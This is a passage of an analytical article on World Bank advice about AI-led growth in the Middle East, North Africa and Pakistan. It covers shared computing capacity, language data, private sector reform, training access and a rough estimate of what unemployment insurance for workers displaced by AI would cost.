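The Bank argues that no country needs to build every part of an AI system itself. High-income countries host 77 percent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, according to News Ghana's *World Bank Report Highlights AI Transformation and Growing Digital Divide*. Lower-middle-income countries have 5 percent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. Sharing language data would also reduce what each country pays for it. If a good collection of spoken Arabic cost $20 million to prepare, ten countries could pay $2 million each instead of each preparing its own.

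Roberta Gatti, the Bank's chief economist for the region, sees the Gulf's computing power, the region's languages and the talent of its middle-income economies as the basis for a regional AI system. According to Sky News Arabia's *البنك الدولي يتوقع انكماش اقتصادات الخليج 4.3% في 2026*, the Bank wants Saudi Arabia and the UAE to share their expertise in building and governing AI, and middle-income countries to supply people and data.

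Sending engineers to Riyadh to supply talent could worsen Pakistan's brain drain. Pakistan would benefit more if they could use Saudi computers from Karachi. The Gulf states would also need a reason to share expensive computing capacity while their economies are shrinking. A new World Bank scheme with Nvidia and Cassava Technologies will let governments pool computing power, but it is mainly for Africa and Latin America, according to PressAfrik's *IA, connectivité et emploi*. North African countries might benefit, but Jordan and Pakistan look less likely to.

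The Bank calls private sector reform a precondition for AI-led growth. This is probably its most important advice, because cheap tools do little for firms that have no reason to improve. It is also the hardest to carry out, since governments would have to expose their own companies to more competition. Pakistan's software association wants local firms to have fair access to public contracts. Days before its chairman spoke to Arab News, the prime minister's office announced that the Chinese company Alibaba had won the contract for an app covering all government services. Alibaba may well have been the best choice, but local firms also need large contracts to gain experience.

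### What the advice offers a displaced worker

Most of this advice would do little for a clerk who has lost their job to AI. Small AI is for people who still have work, and shared computing mainly helps software developers. Private sector reform could create new jobs, but the clerk might have to wait years for one.

Training is more directly useful if a clerk can get a place on a course and employers want the skill it teaches. Women may find it harder to get a place. They make up 16 percent of learners in Pakistan on Coursera, an online course provider, compared with 43 percent worldwide.

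An earlier World Bank report also recommended social protection systems that help workers adjust, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. The UAE already has compulsory unemployment insurance. Pakistan has no general scheme, but one might cost less than its AI plans. A rough estimate puts 1.9 million jobs there at risk. If AI eliminated one in ten of them by 2030, paying each of the 190,000 workers 60 percent of the average wage for three months would cost about $48 million, or one-twentieth of the $1 billion planned for AI. Clerks probably earn more than the average, which would raise the cost, as would running the scheme. Each worker would get about $250, enough to look for another job for a few months but not to train for a new occupation.
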